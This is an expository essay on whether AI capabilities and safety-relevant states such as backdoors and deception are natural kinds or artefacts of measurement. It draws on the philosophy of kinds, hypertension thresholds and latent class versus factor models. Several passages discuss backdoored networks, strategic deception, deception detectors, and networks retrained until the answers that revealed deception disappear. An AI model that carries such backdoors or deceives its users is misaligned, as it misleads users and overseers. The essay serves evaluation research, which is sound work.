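# Whether AI capabilities and safety-relevant states are natural kinds or depend on how they are measured

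## The question and the terms it needs

An evaluator who tests an AI system may report that the network can write working attack code, that it contains a backdoor, or that it is deceiving its user. Such a report implies that the network either has the condition or lacks it, as a patient has or lacks a broken arm. Some categories are what philosophers call natural kinds. Their members share properties for a common reason, so learning about some members supports inference about the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses gold as its stock example. Every sample has the same atomic structure, which accounts for its colour and malleability, so a chemist who identifies a lump as gold can predict that it will dissolve in mercury. Other categories are measurement-relative, meaning that their boundaries, or even their existence, depend on the score, statistical assumptions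 or population that someone chose. It remains an open question whether "capable", "backdoored" and "deceptive" name natural kinds or measurement-relative categories, and the answer may differ among them.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts on example data. Engineers usually call the trained network a "model". Statisticians use that word for the assumptions that let them infer, from observed scores, a property nobody can observe directly. Larsson and Pettersson (2022), in *The nature of psychopathology*, use it in this second sense when they describe psychiatry's diagnostic manual as a measurement model that assumes a clear discontinuity between people who meet the criteria for a disorder and people who do not. An AI evaluator works with both kinds of model, so "the model has two classes" could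 be a finding about the AI system or an assumption the evaluator made. To avoid this ambiguity, this report calls the AI system the network and the statistical assumptions the measurement model.

### What the three claims presuppose

The first claim to consider is "the network can do this task." Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that capability testing had become a government-funded field, while hardly anyone had examined what it means to have a capability. In practice, the evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, explain that this practice assumes a network has a capability if it does well on tasks of the relevant type. They also show that this assumption is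 shaky, since researchers who picked different test questions reached opposite conclusions about whether the same sort of network can reason about other people's beliefs. A low score is ambiguous too, since a network may fail because it lacks the ability, because it did not pick up what the person wanted, or because safety training suppressed an ability that is still there.

Anwar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to distinguish between capabilities that are wholly absent, partly present and robustly present. An earlier paper, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022), also treats capability as a matter of degree, measured by a failure rate, because trained systems make occasional mistakes and a single mistake should not count as a defect. Saying without qualification that a network "can" do something therefore assumes that one stable property underlies its scores and that there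 is a threshold above which the network counts as having that property.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a simple case, a network that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Whether someone planted such behaviour is a historical fact that the training records would settle. To call a network backdoored without those records, an inspector must assume that the planting left a trace in the network that networks without backdoors lack. Responding to a cue is not enough of a trace, because ordinary training also produces cue-driven behaviour. For example, the paper notes that networks differ widely in whether they refuse a harmful request after something like careful reasoning or because a surface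 feature of the wording sets off the refusal.

The claim about deception assumes the most, because it involves beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind study strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds with the shape of its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Only the poker player deceives strategically, and the network with the wrong answers for Alice is probably more like the opossum. Telling such cases apart requires experiments on what the deceiver would have done in other circumstances. For example, a dog that whines at the door so that it can play in the garden may have learnt only that whining opens doors. This simpler explanation is more likely if the dog keeps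 whining when its owner clearly no longer believes it.

*A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies a further assumption, that a state such as deception has a neat counterpart inside the network. "Deceptive" describes a system in terms of intentions, whereas the inside of a network consists of numbers and operations on them. Some descriptions in terms of intentions may have a neat counterpart in those numbers and operations. For example, researchers have found a single direction in the internal numbers of some networks that reliably produces refusals. Other descriptions may have no such counterpart. A chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, but that knowledge lies in the whole search rather than in any single stored number. In the comments, one reader objected that the post goes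 too far, since partial correspondences could still be useful. One of its authors largely agreed, but insisted that nobody should assume a neat counterpart for every state of interest.

### Training runs, activations and indicators

Most of the technical terms come up in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Pythia, a family of language networks that predict the next piece of a text. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the random seed. A training run is one passage from those starting weights to the finished network. During each run, Pythia's makers saved 154 copies of the network, called checkpoints, the last at training step 143,000. The study used networks of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size.

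One of their tests checked whether a network, given a sequence of digits that had begun to repeat, ranked the correct next digit as most likely. At the two largest sizes, all ten networks passed by the end of training. At smaller sizes, some networks never passed, although they differed from the successful networks of the same size only in the seed. The networks that passed acquired the skill at very different points in training.

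The team then examined the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input. In a language network they include attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the processing of the current one. Just before a network acquired the repetition skill, the relevant patterns were nearly uniform. One checkpoint later, some of them concentrated on the preceding digit and others on the digit to copy. Transplanting the later patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. Probes are a less invasive tool. They are simple classifiers trained on activations to predict a label, such as whether the statement a network is producing is false.

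In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, a latent variable is an unobserved property that a researcher infers from several observed scores, called its indicators. Scores on addition problems, word problems and equations might all be indicators of a latent variable called mathematical ability. Choosing a measurement model includes deciding whether the latent variable is a matter of degree or of belonging to a group.

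### Discreteness, kindhood, invariance

The question of whether deception, for example, is "a real category" combines three questions. The first is whether there is a gap between members and non-members, with few or no cases in between (discreteness). The second is whether the members share a cause or mechanism that justifies inferences from one to another (kindhood). The third is whether the category survives a change of metric, measurement model or population (invariance). Gold meets all three conditions: no element lies between gold and its neighbours in the periodic table, its atomic structure explains its other properties, and different laboratory methods pick out the same samples. Categories often meet some of these conditions but not others.

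High blood pressure shows why. Barritt (1986) said in *Appreciating Hypertension, Quicksands and Firm Ground* that "the first problem with hypertension is to decide what it is", and physicians still haven't settled the definition. A reading consists of two pressures, one while the heart contracts and one between beats. Flacco, Minoia and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, traced the definition through 32 official guidelines. The World Health Organization's first threshold, in 1978, was 160/95. By 1993 it had lowered this to 140/90, the threshold European societies also chose. American cardiologists lowered theirs to 130/80 in 2017. Someone with a steady reading of 135/85 therefore has hypertension under the American definition but not the European one.

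Hypertension is not invariant as a yes-or-no category. The American change raised the share of adults with the condition from 32% to 46%, according to *International Guidelines for Hypertension*, although nobody's physical condition had changed. The effect of moving the cut-off also depends on who is measured. In *Older age and sex differences in the proportion of vital signs*, lowering the cut-off for the upper number from 140 to 130 raised the proportion of abnormal readings from 13.3% to 27.0% among women aged 45 to 54, and from 39.8% to 57.5% among women aged 85 and over, a much smaller relative increase.

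Hypertension is also not discrete. Cardiovascular risk rises without a step from an upper blood pressure reading of 115 to beyond 180, so it provides no natural threshold. *Hypertension is a genetic condition* summarises a dispute between two British physicians over the cause. Robert Platt attributed the condition to single mutations with large effects, and George Pickering to the combined effect of hundreds of genetic variants and the environment. The cause bears on whether hypertension is discrete, because a single mutation with a large effect could separate its carriers from everyone else, while hundreds of small influences would normally produce a smooth spread. Pickering's view has largely prevailed for the common form of the condition.

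High blood pressure is a real condition, even though the cutoff for diagnosing it is a convention. It has causes, it damages arteries, and a high reading helps predict strokes and the effects of a drug. It resembles a natural kind in some respects but not others, because patients share the harmful pressure and its effects but develop it from different causes.

A group can also have a sharp boundary without its members sharing a cause. Cars that won't start on a cold morning are an example. An engine either runs or it doesn't, but one car may have a flat battery, another an empty tank and a third a broken starter motor, so diagnosing the first doesn't help with the others. Psychologists face the same problem with taxa, which are latent groups that exist whether or not anyone draws a cut-off. In *The taxon concept is not taxonic*, Haslam (2009) warned against drawing strong conclusions about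 causes from the discovery of a taxon.

A gap can also be an artefact of measurement. A pass mark divides exam papers into two groups even when the marks are evenly spread. A measurement model can do the same thing less visibly. According to *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, a model with separate classes may fit a set of data well even though a model with a continuous property fits it too. Evidence of two groups is therefore stronger when it persists under a different score and a different statistical method.

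### The unit of analysis

Anyone asking whether a property is discrete must first say what they are sorting. In AI research, this could be different networks, training runs of one recipe, checkpoints of one run, or single responses of one network. An answer for one of these units does not carry over to the others.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training sentences fit two rules, the correct grammatical rule of English and a cruder one based on word order. On the test sentences, a network that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that follows word order scores 0%. They trained networks of six layers (successive stages of computation) from 80 random seeds, and most runs ended at 100% and some at 0%. These clusters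 remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of the probability the networks gave to the correct answers, so the marking scheme did not create them. The clusters did depend on the population of networks, since networks of three layers formed a single group around 70%.

Whole networks fall into two groups here, those that have the rule and those that don't, but a single network's responses can still follow the rule with varying confidence. In a successful network, the probability assigned to the correct next word could range smoothly across test sentences from barely sufficient to nearly certain. The reverse is true of the three-layer networks, which don't divide into those with a rule and those without. Their scores cluster around a middling value, even though each answer is marked either right or wrong.

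Everyday talk about deception has the same ambiguity. Asking whether a network is deceptive means comparing it with other networks, while asking whether it is deceiving the user now means comparing its responses with one another. If researchers train a probe on honest and dishonest answers from one network, the probe addresses only the second question. A sharp division among those answers would not establish that networks divide into honest and deceptive kinds.

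### Why a yes-or-no detector needs an answer

When builders of a yes-or-no detector label the examples used to train or grade it, they assume that each example either has the property or lacks it. Smith and colleagues argue that for strategic deception, the field does not yet have the examples it needs, ones that a careful person could confidently call deceptive or honest. If the property varies by degree, the labeller has to choose a cutoff, and the detector's accuracy then partly reflects agreement with that choice.

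Whether a safety-relevant state is a natural kind matters just as much when testing detectors for it. Researchers often test detectors on problems they planted in a network, and hope the detectors will also work on problems that arise unplanned. For that to happen, the planted and unplanned problems must share a mechanism. Smith and colleagues caution that reflex-like and strategic deception may have little in common inside the network. If so, a detector could catch every strategic case and miss the reflex-like ones, and a test set that mixes the two would give unclear results about both.

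A cut-off can still be legitimate where no gap exists. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains how the choice of cut-off depends on the structure of the trait being diagnosed. If there are two real groups, the cut-off should be the score that best separates them, but if there is a continuum, the reasons for the cut-off have to come from outside the diagnosis. American cardiologists had such reasons for their 2017 blood pressure cut-off, chiefly a trial in which treating patients to a lower pressure prevented cardiovascular events. For an AI system, the reasons would be the consequences of missing a dangerous case and of raising a false alarm, which vary with where people use the system.

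## What makes a category a natural kind

Philosophers of almost every school count gold as a natural kind, but they disagree about harder cases such as tigers and weeds. Tigers vary a good deal, and their distant ancestors weren't tigers. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so the same poppy can be a weed in a wheat field but not in a garden. The categories "capable" and "deceptive" could each turn out to resemble gold, tigers or weeds, and theories of natural kinds differ over what would decide which.

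### From shared properties to shared causes

The debate goes back to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who asked what distinguishes a good scientific classification from an arbitrary one. Khalidi's *Cognitive Kinds* quotes Whewell's rule that a classification "must serve to assert general propositions", and Mill's principle that members of a class should have as many properties as possible in common. John Venn, who popularized the term "natural kind", held that uniformities in nature allow us to make inferences from one member of a kind to another. Gold and tigers support such inferences. The category of weeds supports few, since poppies, brambles and bamboo have little in common except that people don't want them where they grow.

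W. V. Quine emphasized similarity. Buckner's *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* quotes Quine's suggestion that kind and similarity are variants "of a single notion", and his worry that similarity has dubious scientific standing. The difficulty is that things resemble each other in some respects and not in others. Fool's gold looks very like gold but is a different mineral, and chihuahuas and mastiffs are both dogs though they don't look much alike.

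In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that a natural kind has a hidden essence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an essence is a property that all members of the kind have and nothing else has. It is usually an inner structure, and it belongs to the kind in every possible world. On this view, a metal that fooled every jeweller but had different atoms wouldn't be gold. Weeds have no such essence, and tigers, one of the original examples, don't fit well either. Natural selection depends on heritable differences among the members of a species, so biologists don't expect to find one genetic code that all tigers share.

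Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters doesn't require the members of a natural kind to share an essence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which applies the theory to AI evaluation, lists three conditions. The kind's properties tend to occur together, causal mechanisms keep them together, and the boundary may be fuzzy, with different members realising the cluster in different ways. Tigers qualify, because interbreeding, shared ancestry and adaptation to a habitat keep their traits together, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The paper also points out that such mechanisms can work at more than one level. Brain development helps to keep reasoning and memory together within one person, while schooling shapes how abilities correlate across a population, so a cluster at one level needn't exist at the other.

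Khalidi finds even Boyd's conditions too strict. He describes kinds as nodes in causal networks, meaning properties, or sets of properties, that have systematic causal connections to others. No single mechanism has to hold the set in balance. An example is Khalidi's treatment of viruses, described in Brigandt's *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, in which each stage of the viral life cycle causes the next. Matthew Slater relaxes the conditions further, requiring only that the properties cluster stably, for whatever reason. Brigandt thinks this suits some psychiatric disorders, where researchers are convinced that the symptoms mark a genuine disorder but don't know its cause. Similarly, people who test AI systems are often convinced that a pattern of behavior marks a genuine capability or state but don't know its cause.

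Weeds come a little closer to being a natural kind on the causal theories than on Mill's. Ploughing kills slow-growing plants and spares those that sprout quickly and scatter many seeds, so the weeds of ploughed fields tend to share these traits for a common reason. Someone who started from the farmer's category could discover a causal category that partly overlaps with it. The poppy in the garden would belong to the causal category but not to the farmer's. Research that starts from networks labelled "deceptive" could likewise discover a causal category that only partly matches the label.

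### Kinds and human purposes

John Dupré argues that nature contains many legitimate divisions, perhaps more than human classifications can ever capture. Biologists, for instance, define species in several ways that don't always draw the same boundaries. Brigandt gives the example of *Anopheles* mosquitoes, which transmit malaria. A definition based on interbreeding once helped biologists tell the species apart and so understand how the disease spreads. More recently, some biologists have preferred a definition based on evolutionary descent, because its finer distinctions help in fighting malaria. A pluralist like Dupré can accept both sets of species as real. He could also accept a farmer's grouping of plants, provided it follows actual differences between them.

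Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, begins by questioning realism, the view that facts about which kinds are natural don't depend on people. Scientists choose their categories partly because of what they want to predict and explain. Their success shows that the categories serve those goals, but not that they are privileged independently of those goals. She therefore lets kinds depend partly on inquirers, but not on just any aim inquirers might have. If people had cared only about picking out a group of three ceiling fans and one particular geranium, that group still wouldn't be a natural kind.

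Her solution is that natural kinds are the categories that serve both actual inquirers and most "neighbouring agents", whose epistemic aims and mental capacities differ somewhat from ours. She calls such categories bottlenecks because inquirers with many different purposes arrive at them. Neurons are an example, because they help explain so many kinds of behaviour, in snails as well as seals, that scientists with other interests would probably still need the concept. Gold should count as a natural kind for the same reason, but "weed" should not, since inquirers who grew no crops would have little use for it.

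Brigandt objects that this leaves out the purposes people have, though he reads Franklin-Hall as requiring a kind to serve every possible aim, which is stronger than what she wrote. He proposes that philosophers examine each kind together with the specific aims it serves, including practical and political ones. For example, the Alabama sturgeon counts as critically endangered because biologists recognised it as a species rather than as one population of a larger, safer species, and the aim of conserving it played a part in that debate. Aims can also conflict, because splitting species too finely produces more small populations than anyone can protect. On Brigandt's approach, "weed" can be a good category for farmers. He wants philosophers to give up the term "natural kind". Hacking had already argued in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (2007) that there are only "relevant"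 kinds.

Khalidi replies that human interests determine which causal structures people study but generally don't shape the structures themselves. His point is the more important one for AI testing. A regulator can decide which networks to treat as dangerous based on its purposes, just as a farmer decides which plants to pull up. But one detector will work on both planted and unplanned deception only if the two share a mechanism, and the regulator's purposes can't create that mechanism.

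### Blurred edges and arbitrary gaps

Of these theories, only the one based on essences requires a natural kind to have a sharp boundary. The gulls around the Arctic Circle, a textbook case that Buckner describes, illustrate why the others don't. Each population can interbreed with its neighbours, but the two at the ends of the chain can't interbreed with each other and differ in both appearance and genes. There is no obvious point along the chain where one species becomes the next, but a biologist who knows that a bird belongs to one of the end populations can still predict a lot about it.

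Buckner argues, more pessimistically, that if intermediate cases are common and arise systematically, any boundary between two supposed kinds is arbitrary, and theories based on similarity, including Boyd's, provide no way to tell which boundary is right. How serious this problem is depends on the underlying mechanisms. Sometimes a single mechanism, operating to different degrees, produces the whole range of cases, so they still have that mechanism in common. But if the mechanisms also shade into one another, Buckner thinks that no distinctive similarity remains.

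Buckner's main example is how people represent categories. Novices tend to judge whether something belongs to a category by its typical features, but with experience people rely more on the features that would be ideal for their goals. Researchers have found that tree experts, fishermen and birdwatchers use ideals in this way. Because learning moves people gradually from one way of judging to the other, Buckner doubts that these are two natural kinds of concept, and he extends the argument to any mental representation that learning revises in small steps. Neural networks are also trained in small steps, but their mechanisms don't always change gradually. In the Pythia networks, attention patterns reorganised between one checkpoint and the next.

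If responses ranged continuously from honest to deceptive, that would be evidence against honest and deceptive responses being two separate kinds. A single mechanism could still operate more strongly in some responses than in others.

A sharp boundary isn't enough to make a category a natural kind, as the cars that wouldn't start showed. Franklin-Hall mentions a more extreme case, the group of animals born on a Tuesday. The choice of sample can also create a gap in a property that varies smoothly. If a grocer displays only the smallest and largest pumpkins from a field, customers will see two distinct groups, even if the field also had every size in between. Researchers run the same risk when they compare networks they trained to lie with networks they trained to be scrupulously honest. The gap between the two sets may exist only because nobody trained the networks that would fall between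 them.

### Whether artefacts can form kinds

Networks are artefacts, and some philosophers hold that artefacts can't form real kinds at all. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, traces this view back to Aristotle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Members of a real kind have a principle of activity of their own, with law-like norms for how they come into existence, persist and cease to exist. Mammoths and seaweed have one.
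2. Artefacts have no such principle. What makes something a chair is the function that people gave it.
3. A function doesn't fix an object's physical make-up, so it can't settle which objects belong to the kind or which changes they survive. It is unclear, for example, whether a folded chair that nobody can sit on still counts as a chair.
4. The only precise rule left is that an artefact remains the same object as long as all its material stays the same. That rule is too strict to be useful, because a car would cease to exist whenever a mechanic changed a tyre.
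5. Artefact kinds are therefore not real kinds.

The first premise is the weakest. Anyone who accepts a causal theory of kinds can reject it, because such a theory requires only that the members' properties occur together for a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts synthetic elements among the candidates for natural kinds, although they are made in laboratories, and Khalidi says that artificially intelligent systems are apparently no less real than natural objects. People make artefacts intentionally, but their intentions don't determine all of an artefact's properties. The second premise is also doubtful. The philosopher E. J. Lowe argued that machines such as clocks and engines do have a principle of activity, which is the engineering laws by which their parts work together.

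Even a category based on convention can support predictions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses marriage as an example. Societies decide who counts as married, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. The proper contrast to a natural kind is therefore an arbitrary category, such as "round and green things", rather than an artificial one. Neural networks could form kinds if similar training data and methods gave them clusters of shared properties, but experiments would have to show whether this happens.

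Ferrario tried to define kinds of AI system directly. He began with Carrara and Vermaas's function+ theory, which identifies an artefact by its function, its operational principle and its normal configuration. The operational principle is the set of rules by which the parts together achieve the purpose, and the normal configuration is the arrangement that engineers agree best embodies those rules. Aeroplanes and rockets, for example, both fly, but on different principles and with different configurations.

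An AI system's function is easier to state than its operational principle or normal configuration. The function has the form "to predict X using Y", such as predicting a credit score from financial data, and adding detail produces ever narrower kinds. Systems with the same function have no single operational principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on where people use them and may include fairness or transparency as well as accuracy. Most also lack a normal configuration. Electric kettles have a standard design or a few variants, whereas many spam filters and sepsis predictors follow no common standard. Ferrario concedes that with function+ alone "we will not succeed in our quest".

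He then replaces the missing parts with trustworthiness, which he understands as a set of commitments that a system must meet, such as accuracy above 90%. Two systems of a kind count as identical if they have the same function and the same commitments, and meet those commitments to a compatible degree. This may be a good rule for deciding when an updated medical product needs new approval, but it is less useful for identifying natural kinds. As Ferrario notes, very different networks can meet the same accuracy requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that two systems work alike inside. He also treats the trained network as only one part of an AI system, so his failure with function+ doesn't show that networks themselves lack kinds.

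### Interactive kinds

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "interactive kinds" for categories whose members, unlike gold, can change in response to being classified. When a doctor gives someone a psychiatric diagnosis, the patient may learn how people with that diagnosis are supposed to behave, and may start to behave that way or resist doing so. Hospitals and relatives also begin to treat the patient differently. Over time the people with the diagnosis change, and psychiatrists have to revise their description of it.

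Networks change in response to how they are classified, usually because their developers modify them. Ferrario regards retraining as a redesign that can alter a system's behaviour and sometimes its physical make-up. If evaluators classify a network as deceptive because it gives certain answers, its developers may retrain it until those answers disappear. The retrained network may have lost the tendency to deceive, or it may only have stopped giving the answers that revealed it. In the second case, the old test no longer identifies the networks that evaluators were worried about.

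Unlike Hacking's patients, the network needn't know anything about its label for this to happen. Dog breeding is a closer comparison. Breeders judge dogs against a written standard and breed from the ones that do well, so the breed gradually shifts without the dogs knowing about the standard. Khalidi allows for such cases, since he accepts that human interests can shape a causal structure when people are part of the causal process. A category can therefore change and still be a kind at each stage, as long as its members' properties keep occurring together for a common reason. However, evaluators can't assume that a finding about last year's networks also holds for this year's.

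### Categories that account for correlations

In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2008) gives a different account, on which a good category is a variable that makes its members' other properties independent of one another once it is known. His example is the category "human". Things that talk are also likely to wear clothes, have ten fingers, have red blood and be vulnerable to hemlock, so each property is evidence for the others. Once you know that something is human, however, learning about one property should give you no further evidence about the rest. A person who has lost a finger, for example, is no more likely than anyone else to be a nudist.

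Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an example in which X is a whole number from 1 to 8, Y is a whole number from 1 to 4, and they are either both even or both odd. If you learn that X is 3, you know that Y is 1 or 3. But if you already knew that both numbers were odd, learning X would tell you nothing new about Y. Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. X carries three bits and Y carries two, but together they carry only four, because only 16 of the 32 pairs are possible. The one-bit difference is the information they share, which is just whether they are even or odd.

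Real categories rarely work this perfectly, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. For instance, talking and walking are still correlated among humans, because those who can't talk are often babies, who can't walk either. Psychometricians call the exact statistical form of the idea local independence, and researchers can check how well a proposed category satisfies it. The idea also fits Boyd's theory, since a mechanism that produces several properties is an obvious candidate for the variable that accounts for their correlations. However, the variable may be a convenient summary rather than a cause.

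Independence alone is too easy to achieve. Once you knew a "category" that recorded every property of every object, the properties would be independent of one another, but the category would be useless as a summary. *Natural Latents* (2025), a more recent mathematical treatment, therefore requires both that the variable make the parts of a system independent of one another and that each part carry all the information about the variable. The standard example is a gas at a steady temperature. Widely separated portions of the gas are independent once you know the temperature, and you could find the temperature from any one of them. Temperature meets both conditions, but it varies by degree and doesn't sort gases into groups. A variable that fully accounts for a set of correlations may therefore be a continuous dimension rather than a class.

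## Latent classes, continuous dimensions and why correlations cannot tell them apart

Suppose an evaluator gives several hundred networks nine tests of skill at writing attack code, and the networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The networks might fall into two groups, those with the skill and those without it, or the skill might vary continuously. Both explanations can predict exactly the same correlations between the tests, so the evaluator can't choose between them from the correlations alone.

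### Two measurement models

The explanation with two groups is a latent class model. A latent class is a group that nobody observes directly and within which the indicators are statistically independent. Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, give the standard formula for the probability of a set of answers x:

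$$P(x) = \sum_c \pi_c \prod_j P(x_j \mid c)$$

Here π_c is the proportion of cases in class c, and P(x_j | c) is the probability that a member of class c gives answer x_j on indicator j. You multiply the answer probabilities within each class, weight each product by π_c, and add the results. For example, suppose half of the networks are skilled and pass each test 90% of the time, while the rest pass 20% of the time. The probability that a randomly chosen network passes three tests is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or about 37%. If the tests were unrelated, the overall pass rate of 55% would give a probability of only 0.55³, or about 17%.

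Multiplying the probabilities is correct only under local independence, which here means that the tests are unrelated among skilled networks and among unskilled ones. They correlate across the whole population only because a network that passes one test is more likely to be skilled, and therefore more likely to pass the others. Bayes's theorem gives the probability that a particular network is skilled, which in this example is about 99% for a network that passed all three tests. Stamovlasis and colleagues point out that some cases always end up in the wrong class. Here, one skilled network in a thousand would fail all three tests, and the evaluator would count it as unskilled.

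The explanation by degree is a factor model. With a single factor, the formula is:

$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j$$

The factor f is a continuous latent variable, such as skill at writing attack code. The loading λ_j is how much the score on test j rises when f rises by one unit, and e_j is an error specific to that test. Local independence now means that the errors on different tests are unrelated. Among networks with the same f, an unusually high score on one test doesn't help predict the score on another.

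### One set of correlations, two explanations

A worked example shows how the two models can agree. Measure every score as a distance from the overall average, and suppose first that there are two equal classes. One class averages −1 on every test and the other averages +1, so the class means are 2 apart. Within each class the scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the tests are independent. (When scores are numbers rather than passes and failures, statisticians call this a latent profile model.)

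The covariance of two tests is the average product of their scores, measured from the mean. The errors within each class cancel out, leaving the product of the class means, which is 1 × 1 = 1 in the upper class and −1 × −1 = 1 in the lower class. The covariance is therefore 1. The general formula for two classes whose means are d apart is π(1 − π)d², which here is ½ × ½ × 4 = 1. Each test has a variance of 2, with 1 from the spread within classes and 1 from the difference between classes. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 0.5.

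Now suppose there are no classes. The factor f follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, every loading is 1, and every error has a variance of 1. The covariance of two tests is the product of their loadings, 1 × 1 = 1. Each test again has a variance of 2, so the correlation is 0.5, as before. Adding more tests doesn't help tell the two versions apart, because every pair correlates at 0.5 in both.

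If f in the factor formula can take only the values −1 and +1, each half of the time, the factor model becomes the two-class model. The two versions differ only in whether f takes two values or is spread along a line. They give the same correlations because the correlations depend on the variance of f, which is 1 in both.

A histogram of one test wouldn't reveal the classes either. Two equal groups with bell-shaped scores produce a single peak as long as their means are no more than two standard deviations apart, and the classes in the example are exactly that far apart.

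The result extends to any number of classes. A latent profile model with K classes implies the same covariance structure as a model with K − 1 factors. Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, credit this result to Bartholomew's 1987 book on latent variable models and also cite Molenaar and von Eye (1994). To see why it holds, we can represent each class's average scores as a point in a space with one axis per test. Two points always lie on a line and three always lie on a plane, so K classes differ along at most K − 1 dimensions. Conversely, three classes at the corners of a suitable triangle can reproduce the correlations that two continuous factors produce.

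Lubke and Neale write that if a population consisted of six classes, a researcher who ran a factor analysis would probably find that five factors fitted well. They suspect that researchers mistake classes for factors more often than the reverse, simply because factor analysis is the more popular method. With K classes, fewer than K − 1 factors are enough when the class averages happen to line up. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a paper on survey questions made of gibberish, describes an extreme case in which 200 simulated respondents belonged to four unordered classes with different habits of ticking boxes. A single factor fitted their answers perfectly. Similarly, a factor analysis of benchmark scores can't establish by itself that the factors it produces are continuous.

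### What the raw scores add

The equivalence holds for covariances, but the raw scores contain more information. In the two-class version, each test's scores are slightly flatter than a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, which measures this difference, is −0.5 for these scores and 0 for a bell curve. With 100 networks, chance alone moves this figure by about 0.5, so the difference would be easy to miss, but it would be clear with several thousand.

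Averaging all nine tests helps more, because much of the error cancels out and the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 1/3. The class means are still 2 apart, which is now six standard deviations, so a histogram of the averages has two clear peaks. In the factor version it still has one. Two peaks don't prove that there are classes, because a continuous factor could also have two peaks, with a modest number of networks in between. The comparison only distinguishes classes from a factor that is assumed to be bell-shaped.

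Lubke and Neale tested such comparisons on simulated data, where the true model is known. They generated data with ten indicators from nine models, some with classes, some with factors and some with both, then compared how well right and wrong models fitted each data set. The comparison usually identified the right type of model, and success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many cases each contained. However, the simulated data met all the statistical assumptions within each class, including bell-shaped distributions. Lubke and Neale call this a first step and warn that departures from those assumptions in real data can make the results misleading.

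Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model*, found another limit to the equivalence. A two-class model can match the covariances of a one-factor model, but the one that best fits the data doesn't, because it has to fit the whole distribution of scores. When the data come from a single bell-shaped factor, the fitted two-class model gets the variances right but underestimates the covariances, so some correlation is left over within the classes. A careful researcher might take this as evidence against classes, but one who considers only class models will add a third class.

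### Classes that aren't there

A class model can approximate a continuum by cutting it into slices, and the more data the researcher has, the more slices will seem justified. Similarly, people's bodies vary continuously, but small, medium and large shirts fit them better than a single size does. Adding extra large improves the fit again, but this doesn't show that bodies come in four kinds.

Skewed scores cause a similar error. Household incomes, for example, have a long upper tail that a single bell curve fits badly. Adding a second, wider bell curve over the tail improves the fit, and a researcher could easily report a "high-income class" even though there is no gap in incomes. Lubke and Neale cite simulations by Bauer and Curran showing that departures from the bell shape lead researchers to extract too many classes. They also explain that statisticians combine bell curves either to find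 clusters or merely to approximate an awkward shape, and the curves can fit well in both cases.

Researchers often decide between these purposes before they see any results. In the handbook chapter *Latent Class Analysis and Finite Mixture Modeling*, Masyn (2013) calls an application "direct" when the researcher assumes that the differences in a population come from two or more distinct subgroups. Such an analysis can estimate how large the subgroups are and how they differ, but it assumes that they exist.

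A two-class model can also assign cases to classes with high confidence when the classes don't exist. In the continuous version of the example, a network that is half a standard deviation above average in skill, and whose nine scores average 0.5, is near the middle of the continuum, where networks are most common. The two-class model would still put it in the upper class with a probability of more than 99.9%.

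*The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems* suggests that real data produce such artificial classes too. Across four samples, a model with three dimensions accounted for people's reported difficulties with others better than a model with any number of classes, and it also predicted better. One criterion for choosing the number of classes indicated very few, while the rest indicated the most complex solution considered.

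### How researchers choose the number of classes

Adding a class almost always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Most rules use the likelihood L, the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. Padgett and Tipton (2020), in *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators*, set out the usual ones. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 log L + 2p, where p is the number of free parameters (the quantities being estimated). The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 log L + p log n, where n is the number of cases. Lower values are better on both, and BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily in all but the smallest samples. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether one more class improves the fit by more than chance would.

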